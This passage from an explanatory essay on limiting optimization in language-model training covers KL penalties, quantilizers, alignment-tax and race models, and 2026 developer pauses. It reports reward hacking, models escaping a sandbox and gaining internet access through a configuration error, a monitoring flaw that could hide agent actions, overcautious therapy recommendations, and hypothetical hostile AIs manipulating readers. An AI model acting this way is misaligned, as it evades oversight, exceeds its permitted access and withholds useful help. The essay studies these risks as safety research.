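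*Correlated Proxies* uses a steadier estimate, which it credits to the researcher John Schulman:

ln(π/P) + P/π − 1.

The added part averages zero. Suppose the reference policy chooses between two words with probabilities of 25% and 75%, and the trained model gives each 50%. The plain estimate is 0.693 nats for the first word and −0.405 for the second, while the steadier one is 0.193 and 0.095. Both average 0.144 nats, which is the true divergence.

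Putting the steadier estimate directly into the loss changes which divergence training reduces. Training follows the slope of the loss at the sampled tokens, and for this estimate the average slope is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over what the reference policy would write. That divergence mainly penalizes a model for doing less of what the reference policy often does. Suppose a model raises a one-in-a-million action to 50% and otherwise keeps the reference proportions. The usual divergence is 6.2 nats, but the opposite one is only 0.69. A developer who worries about rare catastrophes would want the usual direction, and can restore it by also accounting for how training changes which tokens the model samples.

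### Steering towards a target

Ziegler's team found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences, which made the models hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let the program adjust β to reach it:

e = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 6 nats and the model is at 9, the error is 50%. The program caps this at 20% and raises β by 2%. If the model is at 5.7 nats, β falls by 0.5%. Because no update changes β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

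The KL targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive story continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones, or about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token, since the continuations were about 24 tokens long. Kwa and colleagues describe this kind of adjustment as common.

A KL target is a weak safety limit because it works in both directions. Whenever the model's divergence from the reference policy is below the target, the program lowers the KL coefficient until the divergence rises. The target also applies to an average over many prompts, so the divergence on an unusual prompt could be much larger.

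### Published settings

Later developers often went back to a fixed β. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a penalty with β set to 0.02 to reduce over-optimization of the reward model when training InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) followed earlier practice in adding a penalty, but set β to only 0.001 and noted that the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. Meta used the penalty for its Llama 2 models to keep training stable and prevent reward hacking, according to its 2023 report.

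The more recent settings in the table come from work on mathematics and reasoning: reports by the Chinese company DeepSeek on DeepSeekMath (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 report (2024), and DAPO (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model.

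| Model | β | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, story continuations | Adjusted to reach 6 or 10 nats | Human preference, standard deviation of 1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 0.1 for news articles, 0.03 for Reddit posts | Human preference, standard deviation of 1 |
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | Human preference |
| Bai and colleagues | 0.001 | Human preference |
| Llama 2 | 0.01 for the two smaller models, 0.005 for the two larger | Human preference |
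| DeepSeekMath | 0.04 | Learned reward model for mathematics |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.05 | 10 points for a correct answer |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.001 | Rules that check the answer and its format |
| DAPO | No penalty | Rule that checks the answer |

### Why the coefficients do not compare

The values of β in the table range from 0.001 to 0.1, but a smaller β does not always mean stronger optimization, because the strength depends on β relative to the spread of the rewards. For Gaussian scores with standard deviation σ, the best KL-regularized policy has a divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats. Ziegler and his co-authors scaled their rewards to σ = 1, so β = 0.1 corresponds to 50 nats. Doubling every score without changing β would raise this to 200 nats. Real training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, and real scores are only roughly Gaussian, so these figures show the effect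 of scale rather than the divergence of an actual model.

InstructGPT and the Anthropic models are easier to compare, because in both projects a difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to another. A response that scores one point higher should be preferred 73% of the time. With InstructGPT's coefficient, a divergence of 100 nats would reduce the reward by 2 points, the difference between two responses when people prefer the better one 88% of the time. With Anthropic's coefficient, it would reduce the reward by 0.1 points, equivalent to a preference of 52.5%. Bai and his co-authors report that divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so their penalty can't have had much influence.

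The formula can also differ between papers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares AI feedback with human feedback, uses an objective of (1 − β) times the reward minus β times the divergence. Each nat of divergence therefore offsets β/(1 − β) units of reward, so at β = 0.5 one nat offsets one unit.

Changing the shape of the reward has a similar effect. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) passes scores through a function that levels off once a response is good enough. Further divergence then adds almost no reward, so in the experiments it took a smaller coefficient to reach the same divergence as with raw scores.

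GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If a model solves half of its attempts at a problem, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the division doubles the value of a correct answer. If it solves 1% of them, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and the division multiplies that value by ten. The same KL coefficient β is therefore about five times weaker, relative to the reward, on the harder problem, so the KL penalty restrains the model least when it makes a discovery it rarely makes.

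The divergence a model reaches is a better basis for comparison. Ziegler's models moved 6 or 10 nats from their reference policy over short passages, and Anthropic's moved up to about 100 over longer responses. A quantilizer with a divergence of 100 nats would have a q of about 4 × 10^(−44), and the rule of Aouad and colleagues would require around 10^43 comparisons to justify that q. But much of the divergence in reinforcement learning consists of changes in wording, so Anthropic's models did not necessarily undergo such extreme selection.

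### Training on checkable answers without a penalty

One of the main reasons for the KL penalty becomes weaker when a program can check whether an answer is correct, because the model can't raise its score with flattering or long-winded answers, as it can with a learned model of human preferences. DAPO drops the penalty altogether, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. Dropping the penalty also saves the computation needed to run the reference policy on every response.

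The situation is different with a learned reward model, such as InstructGPT's. When Ouyang et al. set β to zero, people rated the results poorly, even though the training also mixed in ordinary text to preserve the model's earlier abilities.

A checker removes errors only in what it checks. If a coding agent gets a point whenever its program passes the tests, the score is the same whether or not the program also deletes somebody's files. A model of human programmers would rarely write such a program, and the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that discourages the trained model from writing such programs more often.

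### Replacing the reference policy

Some developers keep the penalty but move the reference policy. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which developers alternate between training a reward model and a policy, using each round's starting model as that round's reference policy. DeepSeek updated the reference within a single run, replacing R1-Zero's reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps. ProRL, a method for prolonged training, also resets the reference policy so that the model can keep improving.

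With resets, the total divergence can grow much faster than the sum of the divergences in each round. If training reaches the best policy in each round, the first round multiplies every output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). The second round multiplies it by the same factor again, so the combined factor is proportional to exp(2r/β). After m rounds, the model is the same as one trained in a single round with a coefficient of β/m.

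The battery laboratory illustrates the effect on risk when β is 2 in every round and only experiment A can set the cells on fire.

| Rounds | Divergence from the latest reference (nats) | Divergence from the original (nats) | Chance of A | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 11% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.96 | 42% | −12.7 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 3.32 | 74% | −27.8 |

A developer who watched only the first column of divergences would think that training was settling down. The total in this example can't exceed 4.6 nats, because A has a base probability of 1%. With Gaussian scores, the total has no ceiling. If the first round uses K nats, the total after m rounds is m²K, so ten rounds of 5 nats each put the model 500 nats from its original base distribution.

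DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference model every 400, which makes 26 periods. If each period had reached its best policy, the result would have matched training against the original base model with a β 26 times smaller than the published one. Four hundred steps are probably too few for that, so the true factor is unknown. The published β of 0.001 penalizes moving away from a recent version of the model, and it puts no lasting penalty on moving away from the base model.

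### Different penalties for different tasks

A single β can be too small for one purpose and too large for another. Bai and his co-authors trained one model to be both helpful and harmless. Earlier in the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. They concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. A model can score well on harmlessness by refusing, which is much easier to learn than being useful.

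In its V3.2 report (2025), DeepSeek says that different domains benefit from different KL penalties, and that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. DeepSeek also corrects the gradient of the divergence estimate so that it penalizes KL divergence in the usual direction. The benefits it reports are better performance and more stable training.

Other researchers vary the penalty by response pair or by token. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, adapt β to each pair of responses in the preference data. Their method did better on general chatbot benchmarks than other ways of relaxing the penalty. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* weights the penalty at each token by how certain the original model was, so the trained model is penalized less for exploring where the original model was unsure. This worked better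 than the standard penalty in experiments on adding long numbers.

That weighting makes sense for arithmetic, but it could be dangerous for an agent in an unfamiliar situation. Cohen and colleagues showed that an optimizer can exploit an imitator's uncertainty in such situations, and a discount would further reduce the KL penalty for doing so.

Robotics has the opposite problem, a penalty that becomes too strong. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied reference policies that neural networks had learned from expert movements. The policies' variance shrank in situations far from those demonstrated, although the networks had no relevant examples there. For Gaussian policies, part of the divergence is the squared distance between the two policies' average actions, divided by twice the reference policy's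 variance. If the reference policy's standard deviation shrinks tenfold, this part grows a hundredfold, and the penalty pulls the robot hard towards a bad guess. This made training slow and unstable.

Rudner and his co-authors replaced the network with a statistical method whose uncertainty increases farther from the demonstrations, and the robots then learned much better. So the strength of a limit depends on both β and how confident the reference policy is. A reference policy that is less certain in unfamiliar situations helps an agent learn there, but also gives it more room to do things that no expert would.

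### What developers tune for

Ouyang's team chose the KL coefficient β for InstructGPT by training models with a range of values and asking people to rate the outputs. Values of about 0.01 to 0.02 did best, while 0 and 2 did poorly. This method finds a setting that makes typical responses good, but it can't detect a harmful response that appears once in a million, because people rate too few responses to see one.

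Developers can also watch for over-optimization during training. Bai and his co-authors split their preference data in two and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized a language model against one and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second was lower. A developer could stop training around the point where the scores separate. The researchers caution that this test isn't conclusive, since the two reward models may share errors.

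The same paper offers a way to predict how much divergence is needed to reach a given reward. During training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, with nearly the same slope for models of different sizes. If this holds generally, a developer could measure the slope on a small model and use it to estimate the divergence a large one will need.

Such predictions are less precise for a single run. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), which proposes an alternative to the usual training algorithm, varied the coefficient and plotted the final score against the final divergence. The points did not form a steadily rising curve, which the paper attributes to substantial noise in training. A small difference in results between two coefficients may therefore be due to chance.

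None of the developers in the table derived β from a limit on harm. Doing so would require an estimate of how often the base distribution produces a catastrophe. β is also the wrong quantity to derive from such a limit, because it is a penalty per nat of divergence, and the total divergence it permits depends on how much reward is available.

### A hard budget in place of a price

Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained an agent to play the teacher. The usual constant penalty per token became too small to matter once the agent found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent that kept the agent from learning at all.

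Suppose a bad strategy requires 20 nats of KL divergence and adds 5 points of reward over a conversation. Only a KL coefficient above 0.25 points per nat would deter it. But an agent usually learns through small improvements, and a coefficient that high would also deter an improvement that requires 1 nat and adds 0.1 points. If conversations become longer, the strategy may earn 10 points with the same 20 nats, and the coefficient would have to double.

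A hard budget avoids this difficulty because the agent can't exceed it, however large the reward. Cohen and colleagues built one into the agent's network. For each token, the network outputs changes to the base model's probabilities and the fraction of the remaining budget to use. The program then mixes the changed distribution with the base model's in the proportion that uses that much of the budget. If the changed distribution would use less than that on its own, the agent follows it without mixing.

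For example, an agent with 16 nats left might use one sixteenth of them, or 1 nat, on a token to which the base model gives a probability of 1%. The mixture can raise that probability to about 36%. If the agent then picks the token, the program subtracts ln 36, or about 3.6 nats, from the budget. If it picks another token, which the mixture has made less likely, the program adds about 0.4 nats.

The researchers started the agent's training with a budget of zero and raised it steadily over the first 3 million of 6 million steps. Seven training runs took about 25 days on two high-end GPUs. The agent adjusted the probabilities of a frozen language model, and the trained part of the agent was tiny by comparison. It is unclear how well the method would work for training a whole language model.

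A hard budget of this kind still limits only an average, so it lacks the protection of a quantilizer's cap. It also renews with every conversation, so an agent that uses 10 nats in each of 1,000 conversations diverges by 10,000 nats in total. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues instead concerns a budget for the agent's whole lifetime. A developer would have to choose one number for such a budget to cover everything the agent will ever do. The agent could also save the budget, acting like the base model until an unprecedented event lets it follow a high-reward strategy with little divergence.

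## What tight settings cost and why developers loosen them

A limit on optimization protects people only while the developer keeps it, and a tight limit makes the agent less useful on every task. The *alignment tax* is what a developer gives up by choosing the safer system. LessWrong's reference page *alignment tax* describes two extremes: one where the tax is zero, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and one where aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. A mildly optimizing agent falls between these, and its developer can lower the tax at any time by changing the number that sets the limit.

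### What the developer of a mild agent pays

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike separates performance taxes (the safer model does worse at a task), development taxes (such as researchers' time and computing costs) and time-to-deployment taxes (the wait before a model is ready). A mild agent can incur all three.

The most obvious drawback of a tight setting is lower reward. In the battery laboratory with Gaussian scores, proposals from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 raised stored energy by 4.7% on average, while a rival with q of one in a million would get about 7%. Leike suggests measuring such a loss by how much extra computation the safer model needs to catch up. A model that always has to take the best of two answers needs 100% more. This measure doesn't work for a quantilizer, because taking the best of more answers is itself stronger optimization. A laboratory that drew enough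 proposals to match its rival's results would also give up its tighter limit.

The quantilizer also needs extra computation, about 100 draws per output when q = 0.01. Distillation replaces much of this repeated computation with a one-time development tax. Leike's rough guess is that aligning InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, and he expects such costs to depend little on a model's size.

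A cautious agent may also refuse some tasks or refer them to a person. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Suppose each task takes an agent one hour, and the agent refers 5% of tasks to a researcher, who also needs an hour. The average cost per task rises from $4 to $11.50. If agents become ten times cheaper, the same referrals raise the average from $0.40 to $7.90, so the relative cost of involving people grows as AI improves.

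Aligning a model also causes delay. Leike recalls that OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3, and later needed only three because it could reuse data and code. He warns that more capable models will need new techniques, so the time may grow again. A developer who wanted to derive q from the frequency of catastrophes would also need time to estimate that frequency.

### Why the size of the tax matters

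Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explains in Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* why a small extra cost for safety is much easier to accept than a large one. He measures that extra cost against the cheapest system that can do the same work. If unsafe systems are more efficient, the resources invested in them grow faster, and a few careless investors can eventually outweigh everyone else. He estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply an investor's share of influence by 30 to 1,000 per decade. By the same arithmetic, a 10% advantage would increase that share by only about 4% to 8% per decade.

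Christiano therefore thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap but probably can't handle a tenfold one. A small gap could be offset by regulation that makes unsafe projects slightly harder, or by researchers' preference for working on safe ones. A tenfold gap would require nearly everyone to cooperate, because even a small amount of unsafe investment would soon matter.

Leike is less optimistic. He thinks that in a market without common rules, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to a competitor. At the prices above, referring three tasks in every 1,000 would by itself raise an agent's cost by more than 10%.

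### What the next step of loosening is worth

How tempted developers are to loosen a limit depends on how much they gain from the next step. The table shows the effect of each step, which makes q ten times smaller and the bound on expected harm ten times weaker.

| Change in q | Gaussian: standard deviations added | Lognormal: average multiplied by | Pareto, a = 2: average multiplied by | Pareto, a = 1.2: average multiplied by |
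|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.91 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.001 to 0.0001 | 0.59 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

With Gaussian scores, the gain shrinks at every step, so a developer who cares about the harm soon has a reason to stop. If the scores are Pareto, each step multiplies the average by the same factor, which approaches ten as the tail index a approaches 1. The gain then grows almost as fast as the permitted harm.

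A KL penalty can make loosening look even more attractive. With Gaussian scores, halving the penalty's weight β doubles the gain in average reward of the best policy under the penalty, but quadruples that policy's divergence from the base policy. The developer sees the higher reward first, and may not know which changes in behavior account for the extra divergence.

### Who gets the gain and who bears the risk

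A developer can quickly see the benefit of loosening the setting. Suppose the battery laboratory changes q from 0.01 to 0.001. The average gain in energy rises from 4.7% to 5.4%, while individual proposals at either setting vary by only about 0.3 percentage points. If the score is accurate, testing ten proposals at each setting would normally show the improvement.

The added risk is much harder to see. If a catastrophe has a base probability of one in a billion, the upper limit on its probability per proposal rises from one in 10 million to one in a million. After 10,000 proposals at the looser setting, the laboratory would still have at least a 99% chance of seeing no catastrophe. But if 1,000 laboratories did the same, the expected number of catastrophes among them could be as high as ten, compared with at most one at the old setting.

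Most of the people harmed by a catastrophe would not be the developer's owners or customers. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, calls safety a common good and says developers lack the incentive to invest enough in it when the danger is human extinction. A worst-case calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose scores are Gaussian and the base distribution has an average hidden loss of 0.1 standard deviations. If the developer bore the whole loss, its best q would be 0.18, with a guaranteed gain of 0.9 standard deviations. If it bore only 1% of the loss, its best q would be 0.0033, which would guarantee it a gain of at least 2.7 standard deviations, while the hidden loss to everyone could reach 30 standard deviations.

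Heavy tails widen the disagreement. With Pareto scores and a = 2, a developer who bears 1% of the loss prefers a q 10,000 times smaller than the one that is best for everyone.

A developer can take such a large step gradually. Halving q from 0.01 adds about 0.2 standard deviations and doubles the permitted harm, which may seem a reasonable trade. But ten halvings weaken the guarantee about a thousandfold, possibly without any visible warning along the way.

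### A model of the race between developers

Competition gives developers another reason to loosen the settings, since a developer who keeps a tight limit may lose to one who doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

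A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting safety.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If all teams have the same safety level and one team lowers its own by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s · e, so the benefit is s · e · ε/µ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. These balance when

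s = µ/(e · n),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. In the second case, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. The leader can afford a safety level of only its lead divided by e, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

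| µ | Enmity, e | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception in the table is the case where µ = 5 and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. Throughout the model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing every team's capability is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but it can be safer when both µ and e are low.

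Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss mild optimization, but the natural counterpart of their µ is how much rivals' base models differ relative to the gain from loosening q. If loosening q adds only 0.7 standard deviations and base models differ by much more than that, the developer with the best base model wins and developers have little reason to loosen. If scores have heavy tails, a developer with a weaker base model could overtake the leader by loosening, which makes the race more dangerous.

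The percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. In the model, teams compete once for a single prize, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release one AI system after another, can learn from each other's accidents and can do harm without being first. The model has no regulator and assumes that cutting safety always helps a team win. A commenter on LessWrong's page *ai arms race* objects that teams may need some safety to build an AI that is effective in the real world.

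### Where loosening stops paying

Over-optimization supports that objection. True reward eventually falls as an agent optimizes an imperfect proxy harder, so a developer who measures the true reward has a selfish reason to stop pushing it further.

The setting with the best average reward can be far looser than the one that keeps catastrophes rare. With 300,000 comparisons, the rule that Aouad and colleagues propose would allow a q of one in 300,000. A catastrophe with a base probability of one in a billion could then happen as often as once in about 3,300 tasks. With a better proxy, the setting with the best average reward is looser still. Developers who can check answers automatically have sometimes dropped the penalty.

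Customers can also reject an unreliable system. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. On average, people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 base model with 175 billion. The alignment tax was negative for these users because the base models were not trained to help them.

Developers have a reason to prevent faults that customers often encounter. A customer who uses an agent for 1,000 tasks will probably notice a fault that occurs once in 100 tasks, but has only a 0.1% chance of encountering one that occurs once in a million. Customers may also dislike the precautions themselves. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with more conservative restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which became more widely used. Leike cautions that the products also differed in other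 ways.

### Restraint in 2026

Developers' conduct in 2026 shows both pressure to drop a commitment that could hold them back and some willingness to accept that disadvantage. In February, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. It no longer promised to pause when it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its position resembles that of the leader in the race model, whose lead limits how much safety it can maintain.

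OpenAI paused work several times. Heath (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to contain it. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. During this pause, on September 28, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Training resumed on October 1, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

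OpenAI later said the September pause had a "real competitive cost". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the "costly delays" the company had accepted. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

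Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently do not always punish a delay. But one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and rumours of a breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the preceding weekend.

So both companies have accepted delays in deployment, at least ones lasting weeks. OpenAI's pauses in training came after its models had escaped containment, when the danger was already visible. The risk from a slightly smaller q may not be visible beforehand.

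All of these cases concern pausing and release, not the values of q or β. A company could pause for a month and then train with a weaker KL penalty. A pause is hard to hide from employees, customers and investors, but hardly anyone outside a company would notice a change in a training coefficient.

### Keeping a limit in place

*alignment tax* describes Christiano's two responses to the alignment tax, which are to make developers willing to accept it and to reduce it. A mild agent's tax is easier to accept in uses where the agent has no direct competitors. Leike argues that automated alignment research is such a case, because researchers can share its results freely. If the research for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget, a tax of 1,000% raises the cost to only 11%. He thinks even a hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable there, though delay would still matter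 because alignment research has to keep up with capabilities.

A developer can also derive q from the proxy's measured error, as Gillen proposes, before seeing how much reward a looser setting would bring. Anyone who later wanted a smaller q would have to show that the proxy had improved. This guards against gradual loosening, but the developer still chooses the error estimate and the acceptable loss, and could relax either under competitive pressure.

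An outside auditor could check those choices. For a language model, the auditor would need the original base model, the total divergence from it, and a record of any resets of the reference policy or extra selection after training. The value of β alone would reveal little. The auditor would also need a way to confirm that problems have been fixed. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

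Even with audits, a tight limit puts a company at a commercial disadvantage unless competitors accept similar limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices. He says rival companies become more interested in a practice when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. He acknowledges that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading accelerates the field. He therefore proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators embedded in companies.

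One of his proposals would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic says it will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference suggests how much more restraint a developer might accept if the same rule bound its competitors. Anthropic also plans to produce a policy on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

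OpenAI wants common standards for the same reason. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes its proposal that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would rest partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has decided to publish its own progress on it. In the race model, such openness can make competitors take more risks. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and developers can hardly enforce a shared threshold if they don't know who has reached it.

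An agreement on mild optimization would have to cover the base distributions as well as q. Two developers could both promise to keep q at 0.01 or above, but if one base distribution produced catastrophes 1,000 times as often as the other, the quantilizer using it could also produce them 1,000 times as often.

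## Getting superhuman results while staying close to a base distribution

A developer who keeps q fixed can still try to get more from a mild agent by changing something else, such as which author the base model imitates, how many agents share the work, or which effects the limit covers, but each change needs its own safety argument.

### Asking for a more capable author

The simplest change is to the prompt. The developer describes an exceptional author or a long research project, and the base model writes what it predicts that author or project would produce. The model already has the extra ability because it has learned from experts' work, but it usually writes like a more typical author.

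Such a prompt *conditions* the base distribution on an event C, such as "the author is a leading chemist". If C has probability p under the base model, then for any output a,

P(a given C) = P(a and C) / p ≤ P(a) / p,

so conditioning makes no output more than 1/p times as likely. A quantilizer is the special case in which C is "the score is in the top fraction q". Asking for an author the model considers one in 1,000 therefore permits up to 1,000 times the expected harm of the unprompted model, just as q = 0.001 does. The difference is that a quantilizer favours outputs that the proxy overrates, while a prompt favours whatever would make its description appear.

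In an example from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, GPT-3.5 was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and wrote that no single solution exists. When the title began with "ARC Technical Report", after the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, the model wrote a report and described it as a full solution. Such a report may still be wrong, because a prompt can specify what a text looks like and where it appeared, but not that it is correct.

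The developer can also ask for the result of a longer effort. In the battery laboratory, the prompt might contain the first page of a research project and the heading of a report from a year later. To write the report well, the model would have to predict what the researchers learned in between. Current models may not treat this as a real prediction, and may instead write what someone today would invent about the future. GPT-3.5, for example, often judged news articles dated after 2022 to be inauthentic, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Labelling every training text with its true date and web address might help, because the developer could then put a future date in the prompt in the same format.

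### Texts too good for a human author

A more serious problem arises when the prompt calls for something that people would hardly ever produce. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by great human players in 1990, but by 2022 it was most likely played by a computer. Similarly, a model prompted to continue a brilliant piece of research may infer that an AI wrote it, and then predict what that AI would write next. If the model assigns a high probability to such an AI being hostile, the continuation may be an attempt to manipulate the reader.

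Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in 100,000 to a hostile AI already existing in secret, and assumes that this AI would fake whatever text the developer asks for. The table shows how the most likely author of the text changes as the request becomes more ambitious.

| Chance that people would produce the text | Chance that the hostile AI is the author, given the text |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
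| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 91% |

This matters even if the model isn't superintelligent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a human researcher doing his best to act as a hostile superintelligence would be a bad person to take advice from. It also matters even if the training data contains no text by such an AI, since the model only has to assign some probability to one existing.

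One remedy is to describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, for example because a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. This lowers the chance of someone building a hostile AI later, but it can't rule out one that already exists and has faked the evidence of the disaster. Any request less probable than the existence of such an AI is therefore unsafe. Training only on texts from before powerful AI would lower that threshold, but would mean discarding recent data. Removing AI-written texts from newer data would have to work almost perfectly, and a hostile AI could still persuade people to write on its behalf.

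The remaining option is to ask for less. A developer can test requests in order from most to least likely and stop when the outputs no longer improve, since going further adds risk without adding ability. Even with every remedy in place, conditioning can't safely produce work better than some conceivable group of people could do, because only an AI could plausibly have written it.

Paul Christiano has raised the stranger possibility that a predictor might suspect intelligent beings elsewhere of broadcasting its training data in order to influence it. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world out of the many they might imitate, so it would be simpler for the predictor to suppose that the data came directly from one of those worlds. This reply seems right, but it doesn't help with AI authors on Earth, which the model has good reason to believe exist. Cohen and Hutter's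 broader case that imitators are safe applies to a model that predicts people, but a model asked for a text beyond human ability is no longer doing that.

### Dividing the work among many mild agents

People also exceed their individual abilities by working together. *Factored cognition* means splitting a task, such as answering a large question, into small parts that separate workers can complete without seeing the whole, then combining their answers. The extra ability comes from the amount of work and the chance to correct errors.

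Suppose an analysis of why test cells fail takes 50 steps, and a competent person gets each step right 90% of the time. That person gets the whole analysis right only 0.5% of the time. If several agents that imitate such people answer each step independently, and the majority answer is used, the chance of getting the whole analysis right rises quickly as more agents are added.

| Agents per step | Chance that all 50 steps are right | Answers generated |
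|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 3 | 24% | 150 |
| 5 | 65% | 250 |
| 9 | 96% | 450 |

No agent here optimizes. If each answer has a small chance c of being dangerous, the expected number of dangerous answers among the 450 is 450c before the vote removes any. A quantilizer that chose among complete analyses would need a q of about 1/194 to return a correct one reliably, and the upper limit on its expected number of dangerous answers would be 9,700c.

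The votes help only if the agents make different mistakes, and copies of one model often make the same ones. If every copy is wrong in the same way on 2% of steps, the chance of a correct analysis can't exceed 36%, however many copies vote. Somebody also has to divide the task well. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had poor research judgment, which suggests that dividing the task may be the hardest step to automate. A plan can also be dangerous even if each part looks ordinary, and a worker who sees only one part wouldn't notice the danger.

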